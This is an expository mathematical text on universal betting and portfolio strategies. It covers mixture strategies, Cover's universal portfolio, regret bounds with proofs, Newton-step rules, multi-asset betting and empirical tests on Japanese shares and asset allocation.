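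When moves vary in size, the past-average rule suits an investor who wants a guarantee on every sequence with very little computation, provided most moves are near the limits. It bets far too little on small moves. If the market alternates between 0.1 and −0.05 for 200 rounds, the investor with $c=\tfrac12$ ends with 1.06, while the best constant ratio ends with 82. Dividing by $n$ instead does not fix this. Wang and colleagues point out that bets of this type are meant to approximate the Kelly bet for a two-outcome game, and that other distributions require the numerical maximisation.

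Neither formula accounts for patterns in the order of the moves. Kumon and colleagues give the example of a coin that alternates between heads and tails. The next toss is predictable, but the share of heads stays near one half, and the Bayesian investor slowly loses money.

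## Spreading capital over many constant ratios

SOS and the closed formulas use one estimate of the best ratio at a time. The main alternative to SOS is a mixture strategy, in which the investor divides his starting capital among many accounts, gives each a constant ratio, and never moves money between them. Accounts with good ratios grow until they make up most of the total, so his overall bet drifts towards the ratio that works best for the moves so far. The Bayesian rule is a mixture strategy for coin tossing, but mixtures work for moves of any size.

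### A hundred accounts

Kumon and colleagues describe a version that is easy to program. The investor divides the allowed range of ratios into 100 short intervals and opens an account for each with a hundredth of his capital. Each account always bets the same ratio, chosen from its interval. The table shows a version with five accounts on the running example of five heads and one tail, with the tail third.

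| Account's ratio | Start | After two heads | After the tail | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.648 | 0.130 | 0.756 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.392 | 0.235 | 0.645 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.101 | 0.022 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| Total capital | 1 | 1.32 | 0.68 | 1.62 |
| Overall ratio for the next bet | 0 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The investor can combine the five bets into one. Opposite bets cancel, and his overall ratio is the average of the five ratios, weighted by the money in each account.

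With 100 accounts, the bettor's total capital is always at least a hundredth of what he would have if he had used the best account's ratio on all of it. His log capital is therefore never more than $\log 100\approx4.6$ below what the best of the 100 ratios would have given, however long the game lasts. But the best ratio in hindsight may not be one of the 100. If the ratios are the midpoints of the intervals, the nearest one is at most 0.01 away. For a coin whose best ratio is 0.2, that difference reduces log capital by up to 0.00005 per round, which is 0.05 after 1,000 rounds and about 50 after a million. If every move is +1, the top account bets 0.99 instead of 1, and its log capital falls behind by 5 over 1,000 rounds. For any fixed number of accounts, this loss can grow without limit as the game gets longer.

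### Cover's universal portfolio

Thomas Cover's universal portfolio of 1991 avoids this by using a continuum of accounts. The investor spreads his capital over the allowed range according to a density $w(\alpha)$, which plays the role of a prior. Write $K_N(\alpha)=\prod(1+\alpha x_n)$ for the capital of someone who always bets $\alpha$. The investor then has

$$K_N=\int_{-1}^{1}w(\alpha)\,K_N(\alpha)\,d\alpha, \qquad \alpha_{N+1}=\frac{\int\alpha\,w(\alpha)K_N(\alpha)\,d\alpha}{\int w(\alpha)K_N(\alpha)\,d\alpha}.$$

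The second formula is again the average ratio, weighted by money. Cover called the method universal because its regret per round tends to zero on every sequence.

With the uniform density $w=\tfrac12$, small cases are easy to work out exactly. For the moves 1, −0.5 and 0.2,

$$K_3(\alpha)=1+0.7\alpha-0.4\alpha^2-0.1\alpha^3,$$

and the average over the range is $1-0.4/3\approx0.867$. The order of the moves makes no difference, because it makes no difference to any account. SOS ends with 0.86 on these moves and with 0.83 if they come in reverse. Orabona and Jun draw attention to a little-known theorem in Ville's book: in coin tossing, mixtures are the only strategies whose capital never depends on the order of the tosses. They value this because otherwise two people with the same data in a different order could reach different conclusions.

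### The regret of the uniform mixture

Ratios close to the best one do nearly as well, and the uniform mixture puts some capital on all of them, so its regret after $n$ rounds is at most $\log(n+1)+1$ on every sequence of moves.

Let $\alpha^*$ be the hindsight ratio and $\bar K_n$ the hindsight capital. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and consider the ratios

$$\beta=(1-\varepsilon)\alpha^*+\varepsilon\gamma,$$

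where $\gamma$ runs over the whole allowed range. They form an interval around or beside $\alpha^*$ that takes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range, so the investor starts with a fraction $\varepsilon$ of his money there. In each round

$$1+\beta x=(1-\varepsilon)(1+\alpha^*x)+\varepsilon(1+\gamma x)\ge(1-\varepsilon)(1+\alpha^*x),$$

since $1+\gamma x$ cannot be negative. Each of these accounts therefore multiplies its money by at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n\bar K_n$, and

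$$K_n\ge\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\bar K_n.$$

Set $\varepsilon=1/(n+1)$. Then $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is at least $1/e$, which gives $K_n\ge\bar K_n/(e(n+1))$. Taking logarithms completes the proof. The investor doesn't need to know $n$ or $\varepsilon$, because they appear only in the proof. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) proves a general version for bets with $d$ adjustable numbers, where the regret is at most $d\log(n+1)+1$.

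After 1,000 rounds the bound is 7.9. It covers the whole allowed range, so the investor needs neither a safety margin nor training moves. If every move is +1, the bound guarantees a profit from round four, while the SOS bound with a margin of 0.1 guarantees one from about round 4,700.

The bound is also nearly exact. If every move is +1, the uniform mixture has $2^n/(n+1)$ after $n$ rounds and its regret is exactly $\log(n+1)$. On other sequences the regret is usually about half that, and Agrawal and Ramdas prove that it cannot be much less. For moves between −1 and 1 their bound becomes

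$$\log\bar K_n-\log K_n\ge\tfrac12\log V_n-0.92.$$

The second derivative of log capital with respect to the ratio is at most $-V_n/4$ everywhere. The ratios that do nearly as well as the best one therefore lie in an interval of width at most of order $1/\sqrt{V_n}$, and a uniform spread puts only about that share of the capital on them.

### Coin tosses are the worst case

A mixture never has a larger regret on moves of intermediate size than it can have on coin tosses. Any move between −1 and 1 is a blend of a head and a tail:

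$$1+\alpha x=\frac{1+x}{2}(1+\alpha)+\frac{1-x}{2}(1-\alpha).$$

Multiplying this out over $n$ rounds turns $K_n(\alpha)$ into a weighted average of the capital that the ratio $\alpha$ would produce on each of the $2^n$ sequences of tosses. The weights depend on the moves but not on $\alpha$, so the mixture's capital is the same weighted average of its capital on those sequences. If the mixture has at least a fraction $f$ of the hindsight capital on every sequence of tosses, it also has at least a fraction $f$ of the hindsight capital on the real moves, because using one ratio for all the sequences cannot give a higher weighted average than using the best ratio for each.

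The uniform mixture's regret is largest when the tosses are all heads or all tails, where it equals $\log(n+1)$, so the 1 in the bound $\log(n+1)+1$ is unnecessary. Cover and Erik Ordentlich showed in 1996 that putting more capital on ratios $\alpha$ near $-1$ and $1$ improves on the uniform spread. Their density, $1/(\pi\sqrt{1-\alpha^2})$, is the Krichevsky–Trofimov prior written in terms of $\alpha$, and its regret is at most about $\tfrac12\log(\pi n)$ on every sequence.

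The mixture's capital is at least the hindsight capital divided by $\sqrt{\pi n}$, so Orabona and Jun find a guaranteed minimum with one maximisation over the record instead of running the accounts. For the website with 50 clicks from 1,000 visitors, the hindsight capital is 314, so the mixture's capital is at least $314/56\approx5.6$.

### More money near zero

When there is no edge, the hindsight ratio shrinks towards zero, roughly like $1/\sqrt{V_n}$. A uniform spread has very little money there. In 1970 the statistician Herbert Robbins used a density that is much heavier near zero. Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) stretch it over the whole allowed range. For moves between −1 and 1 it is

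$$w(\alpha)=\frac{0.53}{|\alpha|\;\ell\,(\log\ell)^2},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{17.9}{|\alpha|}.$$

Robbins's density puts 53 per cent of the money on ratios smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, where the uniform density puts 1 per cent. To see why this helps, we can divide the positive ratios into bands from 1 to ½, from ½ to ¼, and so on. The uniform density gives each band half as much money as the one before, while Robbins's density gives band $k$ a share that falls only a little faster than $1/k$. If the best ratio is about $1/\sqrt{V_n}$, its band number is proportional to $\log V_n$. The logarithm of capital then falls short of what the best ratio would give by about the logarithm of the band number, or about $\log\log V_n$. An investor who approximates this density with a finite set of accounts should space the ratios the same way, with many of them very close to zero.

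The table gives the regret of three mixtures on 1,000 even-money tosses.

| Heads | Uniform | Cover and Ordentlich | Robbins, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.23 | 3.68 | 0.54 |
| 600 | 3.25 | 3.68 | 3.89 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.03 | 8.03 |

On the balanced record, the investor with Robbins's density keeps 58 per cent of his capital, compared with 4 per cent under the uniform spread. After a million balanced tosses he still has 47 per cent, while the uniform investor has about an eighth of 1 per cent. When there is a large edge, the investor with Robbins's density does worse than the uniform investor, but not by much.

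### Proof for sequences where capital stays bounded

Agrawal and Ramdas prove that the regret is at most about $\log\log V_n$ on every sequence where the investor's capital stays bounded and $V_n$ grows without limit. A simpler version of their argument gives twice that. Take $\alpha^*>0$; the negative case is the same. Log capital is concave in the ratio and equals 0 at $\alpha=0$, so for ratios between 0 and $\alpha^*$

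$$K_n(\alpha)\ge\bar K_n^{\,\alpha/\alpha^*}.$$

The density falls as the ratio moves away from zero, so it is at least $w(\alpha^*)$ on this stretch. Therefore

$$K_n\ge w(\alpha^*)\int_0^{\alpha^*}\bar K_n^{\,\alpha/\alpha^*}d\alpha=w(\alpha^*)\,\alpha^*\,\frac{\bar K_n-1}{\log\bar K_n}\ge w(\alpha^*)\,\alpha^*\sqrt{\bar K_n}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$\log\bar K_n-\log K_n\;\le\;\log K_n+2\log\frac{1}{w(\alpha^*)\,\alpha^*}.$$

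If capital never exceeds some limit, the first term on the right is bounded. The second term is $2\log\ell+4\log\log\ell$ plus a constant, with $\ell$ evaluated at $\alpha^*$. When $|s_n|$ is at least $\sqrt{2V_n}$, the hindsight ratio is at least of order $1/\sqrt{V_n}$, so $\ell$ is at most about $\tfrac12\log V_n$ and the regret is at most about $2\log\log V_n$. When $|s_n|$ is smaller, the hindsight capital is below a fixed limit and the accounts with ratios under $1/\sqrt{V_n}$ still have most of their money, so the regret is even smaller.

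A finer analysis near the peak reduces the factor from 2 to 1. The factor cannot be smaller than 1, because in a fair random game the hindsight log capital keeps returning to about $\log\log V_n$ while the investor's capital stays bounded.

If the investor finds an edge, his capital grows and this argument no longer limits the regret. But the density is everywhere at least about a third of the uniform density, so he always has at least about a third of the uniform mixture's capital, and his regret is at most $\log(n+1)+1.2$. At ticket prices other than one half, the added constant stays below 2.

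Agrawal and Ramdas give much looser bounds for a finite number of rounds. For a claimed click rate of 3 per cent, one of these bounds contains the term $2/0.03^2\approx2{,}200$. They did not try to optimise these constants, and the logarithmic bound is the useful one at rates this low.

### The cost of leaving out large ratios

Orabona and Jun had already used Robbins's density for outcomes between 0 and 1, but only on ratios between −1 and 1. A forecast of $m$ allows a wider range, from $-1/(1-m)$ to $1/m$, and their mixture puts no capital on the rest of that range.

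Agrawal and Ramdas show the damage with a market that plays 1 in every round. The best allowed ratio is $1/m$, which multiplies capital by $1/m$ each time. The best ratio in the restricted mixture is 1, which multiplies it by $2-m$. The regret is therefore at least

$$n\log\frac{1}{m(2-m)},$$

which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For $m=0.5$ the loss is 0.29 per round, and for $m=0.03$ it is 2.8.

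Less extreme records have the same problem. Suppose again that the true click rate is 10 per cent but the website claims 3 per cent. After 1,000 visitors, an investor who caps his ratio at 1 has roughly 1/300,000 of the capital the Kelly bet would have given him.

Restricting the ratios to between −1 and 1 does little harm when the investor finds no edge. By concavity, log capital at a ratio of 1 is at least $m$ times log capital at $1/m$, so if every ratio between −1 and 1 has earned little, ratios outside that range cannot have earned much either. The restricted mixture falls far behind only while its own capital is growing fast. This was acceptable to Orabona and Jun, who wanted narrow intervals for an unknown mean. It is not acceptable to someone who wants the money, and the full-range density has almost no extra downside.

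### Splitting capital between two strategies

An investor who cannot decide between two strategies can use both. He gives a share $s$ of his starting capital to strategy A and the rest to strategy B, lets each run on its own money, and never rebalances. His capital is

$$K_n=sK^A_n+(1-s)K^B_n.$$

Neither term can be negative, so $K_n\ge sK^A_n$ and $K_n\ge(1-s)K^B_n$. In terms of regret,

$$R_n\le\min\left\{R^A_n+\log\frac1s,\;\;R^B_n+\log\frac{1}{1-s}\right\}.$$

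A bettor who splits his capital equally between strategies A and B always has at least half the capital he would have had by using the better one alone. His log capital is therefore at most 0.69 lower, however long the game lasts, and his long-run growth rate equals the higher of the two strategies' rates. This holds for any two strategies, so one can be a mixture and the other can be SOS or a human forecaster's hunches.

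An equal split of capital between the Cover–Ordentlich and Robbins mixtures in the table avoids the worst result of each. Its regret is 1.19 with 500 heads, 3.78 with 600 and 4.70 with 1,000.

An investor can also treat cash as one of the strategies. If he keeps a tenth of his initial capital out of the game, his capital never falls below that tenth, and the logarithm of his final capital is lower by at most $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.11$. Moving money from the winning strategy to the losing one would break the guarantee, because the losing strategy could then lose that money too.

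Agrawal and Ramdas need the splitting rule mainly for unbounded outcomes, where they know of no single mixture that has both small regret in fair games and the best growth rate. For bounded outcomes, the full-range Robbins density already achieves both.

### Online Newton steps

Mixtures keep many accounts, and SOS keeps the whole record. In 2018 Ashok Cutkosky and Francesco Orabona proposed a rule that stores only two numbers besides the capital. After each round the investor takes a single step of Newton's method:

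$$\alpha_{n+1}=\alpha_n+\frac{2.22}{A_n}\cdot\frac{x_n}{1+\alpha_nx_n},\qquad A_n=1+\sum_{k=1}^n\left(\frac{x_k}{1+\alpha_kx_k}\right)^2.$$

If the result is above ½ or below −½, he uses that limit instead. The last fraction in the first formula is the slope of the round's log gain at the ratio he bet, so he moves in the direction that would have increased his capital more. $A_n$ adds up the squared slopes, which for the logarithm are also the curvatures, so the steps shrink as more rounds are played.

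The rule has logarithmic regret against constant ratios between −½ and ½, and its computation per round does not grow with the number of rounds. It can be erratic early on. In the running example, the investor uses ratios of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, then moves to −0.19 after the tail, so he is betting on tails just before three heads. He finishes with a capital of 0.97, compared with 1.52 for SOS.

If the best ratio is outside the limits, the bettor falls behind in proportion to the number of rounds, as SOS does with a margin of 0.5. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* adapts the limits to the ticket price, which helps at extreme prices. Chen and Wang's penalty method removes the limits. Orabona and Jun consider all these fast methods suboptimal. They argue that combining a mixture's regret bound with the hindsight capital gives a tighter result for someone who needs to know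 only the final capital.

### Mixtures or SOS

For a single item, the mixture takes less computation than SOS. A hundred accounts need 100 multiplications a round, or 150,000 over 1,500 rounds, compared with about a million terms for SOS. With several items the mixture takes more, because a grid equally fine in each direction needs 10,000 accounts for two items and 10 billion for five. Kumon and colleagues note that the integration becomes heavy in high dimension, whereas the maximisation in SOS remains straightforward. Random samples of accounts can approximate the integral, but the versions with proven guarantees are very slow.

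The mixture has clearly stronger guarantees than SOS. Its logarithmic bound holds for every sequence and every allowed ratio, whereas SOS has such a bound only with a safety margin, and therefore only against a narrower range of ratios.

Actual results are much closer. With two training moves of ±1, SOS has the same capital as the uniform mixture in coin tossing. On other records, neither is consistently better in these calculations.

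| Moves | Best constant ratio | Uniform mixture | SOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 1, one of −1 | 4.29 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 1, −0.5, 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 0.2, −0.5, 1 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 and −0.05 alternating, 200 rounds | 82 | 10 | about 12 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 2,000 rounds | 1,001 | 74 | about 90 |

Kumon and colleagues, the source of the last series, compared SOS with 100 accounts on that series and on the shares of Takeda, Toyota and Kirin, one at a time. They found "no general superiority" for either rule. Four records are limited evidence, and the scaling of the share data uses future information. But the finding fits the theory, since both rules typically lose about half the logarithm of the squared variation. An investor with one item should therefore use a mixture, which has the better guarantee, and an investor with several items should use SOS, which needs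 less computation.

| Situation | Rule | Regret | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, edge not tiny | Bayesian formula | About ½ log n | One fraction |
| One item, moves of any size | Mixture with the Cover–Ordentlich density | At most about ½ log(πn) on every sequence | One multiplication per account |
| One item, perhaps no edge or a tiny one | Mixture with the full-range Robbins density | About log log V if capital stays bounded, at most log(n+1) plus a constant otherwise | One multiplication per account |
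| Several items | SOS with a small margin | Usually about ½ log V for each item; proven bound much larger | A maximisation over the record |
| Thousands of games at once, no room for records | Online Newton steps | Logarithmic against ratios up to ½, proportional to n beyond them | A few operations |
| Two plausible rules | Equal split | At most 0.69 more than the better rule | Both rules' work |

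## Betting on several items, and letting the ratio depend on the past

An investor can often bet on more than one thing in the same round, such as several shares. SOS extends to this case with little change. In round $n$ the market announces $d$ moves, $x_n=(x_n^1,\ldots,x_n^d)$, and the investor chooses one ratio for each item. Capital then changes by the factor

$$1+\alpha\cdot x_n = 1+\alpha^1x_n^1+\cdots+\alpha^dx_n^d.$$

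The ban on debt now applies to all the bets together. If each item can move anywhere between −1 and 1 whatever the others do, every bet could lose in full, so the absolute values of the ratios may add up to at most 1. An investor who bets 0.5 on each of three items respects the limit on each bet, but owes half his former capital if all three lose in full.

### Finding the best set of ratios

The log capital of a constant set of ratios is the sum of $\log(1+\alpha\cdot x_n)$ over the rounds. Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of the ratios, so the sum is still concave, and a search that keeps climbing will reach the highest point. At an interior peak

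$$\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{x_n}{1+\alpha\cdot x_n}=0,$$

which is one equation for each item. For small ratios the solution is close to

$$\alpha\approx V_N^{-1}s_N,$$

where $s_N$ is now the vector of summed moves and $V_N$ is a matrix. Its diagonal holds each item's squared variation, and its other entries hold the summed products of two items' moves.

Those products matter when items move together. Suppose item A has an average move of 0.2 and item B an average of 0. The moves of each have a mean square of 1, and the average product of their moves is 0.5. The formula gives ratios of 0.267 on A and −0.133 on B, although B offers no edge by itself. The bet against B cancels some of A's fluctuation and raises the growth rate from about 0.020 to 0.027. If B's average were also 0.2, the investor would bet 0.133 on each and the growth rate would again be 0.027. Two unrelated items with the same averages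 would give a growth rate of 0.040.

With several items, training on imaginary gains and losses of 1 for each item separately would allow the three bets of 0.5 above. Kumon and colleagues give a safe version that uses one larger gain and one larger loss per item. When all moves lie between −1 and 1, each has size $d/(1-\varepsilon_0)$, which keeps every ratio below $1/d$. In their share test they instead use every combination of +1 and −1 across the items. This lets the investor put nearly all his capital on one item, but the number of imaginary rounds doubles with each added item. Five items need 32 rounds and ten need 1,024, so with ten items the investor starts out betting very cautiously.

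### What an extra item costs

An extra item cannot lower the capital of the best constant ratios in hindsight, because the ratio on the new item can be 0. But the investor has to learn one more ratio, and that costs him capital. The approximation $\log K_N\approx N\,D(g_N\,\|\,g_N^*)-\tfrac12\log[I_N]$ still holds if the determinant of the curvature matrix replaces the curvature in $[I_N]$. If the ratios are small, the determinant of $V_N$ can be used instead. For two items, it equals the product of their squared variations times $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation of their moves about zero. Learning the ratio for each unrelated item therefore lowers $\log K_N$ by about half the logarithm of that item's squared variation, and the reduction is smaller for closely related items.

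Suppose the investor can add a second coin, independent of the first, that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Betting on it adds about 0.02 to log capital per round and subtracts about $\tfrac12\log N$ in total over $N$ rounds, so the gain exceeds the loss after roughly 120 rounds. With a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, this takes about 25,000 rounds.

Kumon and colleagues propose using the approximation to choose how many items to bet on. The investor lists the items in some order, calculates the right-hand side for the first item, then for the first two, and so on, and picks the number of items that gives the highest value. Statisticians use similar criteria to decide how many variables a model should have.

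The criterion doesn't reduce the computation, because $[I_N]$ requires the best ratios after every round, and the actual capital of SOS can be computed directly from those. It is useful because it separates growth from the loss due to learning. An investor who would rather not choose the number of items can split his starting capital equally between the versions with one to five items. His log capital then ends at most $\log5\approx1.6$ below that of the best version.

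### Five shares in Tokyo

Kumon and colleagues tried this on their 1,536 daily closing prices from Tokyo, adding Takeda, Toyota, Kirin, Tepco and a company listed as NNK, in that order. The hindsight log capital rose with each added company, but so did the log capital lost to learning. SOS's actual log capital was highest with three companies, followed by four, two, five and one.

With three items the cost was far below $\tfrac32\log N$, the usual figure for games with a fixed list of outcomes, which would be 10.7 for the roughly 1,270 days of betting. The likely reason is that the moves were small. If a typical scaled move is 0.2, the betting days add only about 51 to an item's squared variation, on top of 8 from the training moves, and learning its ratio costs about 1.0 instead of 3.6.

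The test illustrates the trade-off but gives little reason to expect three to be the right number elsewhere. Five companies form 31 possible groups, and the test covers five of them, all determined by the order of the list. Kumon and colleagues also compared the groups at the end of the period, whereas an investor would have had to choose one at the start. (The scaling of the returns uses the whole period as well.)

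In a 2021 poster, Kumon also got the best result with three shares, though for a different reason. He formed portfolios from eight Tokyo shares, with the same fixed fraction of capital in each. Final capital was 2.62 with two shares, 2.63 with three and 2.18 with all eight. Fixed fractions involve no learning, so the decline comes from the shares themselves. Kumon added them from best to worst individual performance, an order nobody could have known in advance.

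### Prices that follow Brownian motion

Geometric Brownian motion is the standard textbook model of share prices. Each price has a constant average rate of return, called its drift, and its percentage changes fluctuate randomly around that rate. The vector of drifts is $\mu$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma=\sigma\sigma^{\mathsf t}$ describes how strongly the prices fluctuate and how much they move together. Kumon and colleagues extend their step rule to several shares. The investor closes a round whenever the vector of returns since his last trade reaches length $\delta$, and he applies SOS to the resulting moves.

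After a time $T$ the matrix of squared variation is close to $\Sigma T$, if $\delta$ is small. The moves add up to about $\mu T+\sigma W(T)$, where $W(T)$ is random noise whose typical size is $\sqrt T$. Putting both into $V_N^{-1}s_N$ gives

$$\alpha^*_N\approx\Sigma^{-1}\mu+\frac{(\sigma^{-1})^{\mathsf t}\,W(T)}{T}.$$

The noise grows more slowly than $T$, so the second term tends to zero. The investor's ratios approach $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, the inverse covariance times the drift, which is the Kelly bet for these prices. He reaches this bet without assuming a model or estimating a drift, and his log capital grows at the highest possible rate, $\tfrac12\mu^{\mathsf t}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

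For one share, the Kelly bet is the drift divided by the variance. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the economist Robert Merton derived the same rule for an investor with logarithmic utility. According to *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025), slow-growing regret is enough to reach the best growth rate, with several bets as well as one, whichever distribution generates the data, so Brownian motion is not required.

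The convergence is very slow at realistic drifts. For a share with a drift of 5 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent, the Kelly ratio is $0.05/0.04=1.25$, and the noise term has a standard deviation of $1/(0.2\sqrt T)$ after $T$ years. This standard deviation is 1.58 after ten years, more than the ratio itself, and still 0.5 after a hundred. Trading more often does not help, because the noise depends only on the length of time.

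For a long time, learning also reduces capital by more than the drift adds. With steps of 1 per cent and training moves of the same size, learning lowers log capital by about 3.8 over the first ten years, while the Kelly bet would gain 0.31. Growth takes well over a century to make up for this. The reduction is this large because training moves of 1 per cent allow positions of up to 100 times capital, and the investor has to find 1.25 somewhere in that range. Training moves of 25 per cent would limit him to 4 times capital and shrink the ten-year reduction to about 0.7.

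### One ratio after a rise, another after a fall

SOS chooses a single ratio from the whole record, so it cannot exploit a pattern in the order of the moves. Adachi and Takemura let the ratio depend on recent moves. In their simplest version the investor keeps separate records of the rounds that followed a rise and the rounds that followed a fall. In each round he bets the ratio that was best over the record matching the last move. The log capital splits into two separate sums, one for each record, and he maximises each as in the one-item algorithm.

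The idea works for any information the investor has before betting. *An Introduction To Regret Minimization In Algorithmic Trading* describes the general method as running an independent copy of the algorithm for each possible value of the information. *On Universal Portfolios with Continuous Side Information* (2022) attributes the corresponding universal portfolio to Cover and Ordentlich.

The one-ratio investor has a log capital of −3.2 after 1,000 tosses of the coin that alternates between heads and tails. An investor with two records, each with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, has a log capital of 680, because he soon bets nearly all his capital that each toss will differ from the last.

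Learning a ratio for each record reduces log capital. Over 300 coin tosses, learning one ratio reduces it by about $\tfrac12\log300\approx2.9$, and learning two reduces it by about $2\times\tfrac12\log150\approx5.0$. Knowing the last toss adds about $r^2/2$ to log capital per round, where $r$ is the autocorrelation, the correlation between one move and the next. Two ratios therefore need an autocorrelation of about 0.18 to break even over 300 tosses.

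Adachi and Takemura simulated moves that clearly meet this condition. Each move was 0.6 times the one before plus normally distributed noise. The table gives the average log capital over five runs of 300 rounds. In a second simulation, each move depended on the previous two, and the noise carried over from one round to the next.

| Rule | Autocorrelation 0.6 | Dependence on two past moves |
|---|---|---|
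| One constant ratio | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| Two ratios, by the last move | 32.4 | 13.4 |
| Four ratios, by the last two moves | 30.9 | 22.9 |
| Network trained to predict direction | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Best network trained on log capital | 32.5 | 25.2 |

A log capital of 32 means that the investor multiplied his money by about 100 trillion, and no share has ever made that possible. In the first simulation, two ratios achieved nearly all the available gain. The largest move in such a series sets the scale and is about three standard deviations, so the small-edge approximation gives a best ratio above 1 after a rise. Because the ratio is limited, a more refined rule could improve the result only a little. Using four ratios in that simulation only increased the loss from learning, but four did much better than two in the second simulation, where the last two moves both mattered.

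Kumon's poster reports a test of a two-ratio rule on real prices. He recorded Sony's share price every minute and closed a round each time it rose or fell by a fixed step. The rule multiplied the starting capital by 1,185 in 142 rounds, a gain of about 0.05 in log capital per round. On the shares of IHI, an engineering company, the rule took 389 rounds to make a similar profit.

Trading costs, which the poster's formula for capital leaves out, would probably eliminate these profits. The roughness that Kumon measured in Sony's price implies that only about 32 per cent of steps went in the same direction as the step before. If each step is half a per cent, for example, the Kelly bet is a position of about 72 times capital, which the investor has to reverse after most rounds. If trading costs 0.1 per cent of the amount traded, each reversal takes about 14 per cent of his capital.

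### A neural network trained on log capital

Adachi and Takemura also computed the ratio with a small neural network instead of sorting rounds into groups. Its inputs are the last $L$ moves. Each of $M$ hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its own weights, and applies tanh, which maps the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The output unit does the same with the hidden units' results to produce the betting ratio $f(u_{k-1},\omega)$, where $u_{k-1}$ stands for the past moves and $\omega$ for all the weights.

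The investor does not train this network to predict prices. He chooses the weights that would have produced the most capital so far,

$$\omega^*_{n-1}=\arg\max_\omega\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\bigl(1+f(u_{k-1},\omega)\,x_k\bigr),$$

and uses them for the next bet. This is SOS with a formula in place of a fixed ratio, and he refits it in every round.

The sum is no longer concave in the weights, so the search can stop at a local peak that is far from the best one, and the result can depend on the random starting weights. The regret bounds for SOS do not carry over. The units also have no constant term, so reversing the sign of every input reverses the bet. A network that bets 0.3 on a rise after a certain pattern must bet 0.3 on a fall after the opposite pattern, and it cannot reproduce a constant ratio. This suits the simulations, where rises and falls behave alike, but it is a handicap for a share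 that rises after both good and bad days.

In the first simulation, the network with one input and five hidden units did best, with 32.5. Adachi and Takemura tried fifty sizes, and some of the others they report finished as low as 16. The best network beat the two-ratio rule by 0.09 in log capital, an advantage they found by comparing many networks on the same runs.

### Sony, Nomura and NTT

The test on real shares covered 300 trading days from March 2007 to June 2008. Adachi and Takemura report results for 21 network sizes for each share, with one to three inputs and one to nine hidden units. The table gives final log capital. The entries for NTT use only nine sizes because the calculation failed for the other twelve.

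| Rule | Sony | Nomura | NTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant ratio | −1.26 | −1.39 | −1.57 |
| Two ratios | −0.21 | −1.95 | −3.39 |
| Four ratios | −2.30 | −6.41 | −8.69 |
| Network trained to predict direction | −3.84 | −16.05 | −5.67 |
| Best network trained on log capital | 0.58 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Median network trained on log capital | −0.98 | −3.89 | −7.14 |
| Worst network trained on log capital | −2.75 | −22.86 | −15.46 |

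The constant-ratio rule lost on all three shares, by amounts close to its loss in the first simulation, where no constant ratio had an edge. Using two ratios helped only on Sony. Using four was worse than using two every time, and after the 20 starting days each of the four ratios was based on only about five observations.

For each of the three shares, the best network made money, but Adachi and Takemura identified it by its final result. They call the outcome favourable "if we adopt appropriate numbers" for the inputs and hidden units, but the test does not show how an investor could have found those numbers in March 2007. Only five of the 51 usable results are positive, and no network size made money on more than one share. The network with two inputs and two hidden units, which did best on Nomura, lost 10.66 on NTT.

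The losing networks often lost nearly all their capital. One ended with a log capital of −22.86, which would reduce a million dollars to about a hundredth of a cent. It had 27 weights to fit, compared with six for the best network on Nomura, and in the first weeks it had fewer observations than weights.

An investor who did not know which size to use could have divided his capital equally among the 21 networks, without moving money between them later. He would have lost money on both shares, finishing with 0.51 of his starting capital on Sony and 0.35 on Nomura, but the constant-ratio rule lost more, finishing with 0.28 and 0.25. The equal split is the fairer measure of the method because the investor could have carried it out.

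### Newer tests of learning by log capital

Li (2026), in *KellyBoost*, avoided this kind of selection by fixing every setting on prices up to the end of 2012 and then measuring the results once, on 163 roughly monthly decisions from 2013 to 2026. The investor divides his capital among eight assets, including shares, government bonds, gold, silver and cash, and cannot sell short. Li trained two kinds of model to maximise log capital: a neural network, and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. For comparison, he trained the same kinds of model to predict which asset would do best. He ran each comparison twice, once with inputs he built by hand and once with inputs selected by a computer search. The figures are the average log capital gained per decision, multiplied by 100, before trading costs.

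| Model and inputs | Trained on log capital | Trained to name the best asset |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, selected inputs | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Trees, hand-built inputs | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Network, selected inputs | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Network, hand-built inputs | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Training on log capital did better than the alternative in all four comparisons. Li's explanation is that the alternative discards information, because it counts a month won by a fifth of a percentage point the same as a month won by 20 points. The average advantage was 0.18, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.50, so it could be due to chance.

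A more traditional method did even better with the selected inputs. It forecasts each asset's return, then calculates the Kelly portfolio from the forecasts and a covariance matrix. It gained 0.82 per decision, multiplying capital by about 3.8 over the whole period, while the trees trained on log capital multiplied it by 2.2. This difference could also be due to chance. With the hand-built inputs, the traditional method gained only 0.38 per decision.

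Li attributes its success to caution. Returns a month ahead are hard to predict, so the forecasts stay near zero and the portfolio is well spread. The trees trained on log capital put 70 per cent of capital into a single asset on average. When Li replaced their training procedure with a cruder one, which fitted the earlier data much less well, the portfolios became more even and the gain rose from 0.47 to 0.67. This fits the case for betting less than full Kelly on an uncertain edge, because a model that maximises past log capital makes the full Kelly bet on its own estimates even when they are wrong.

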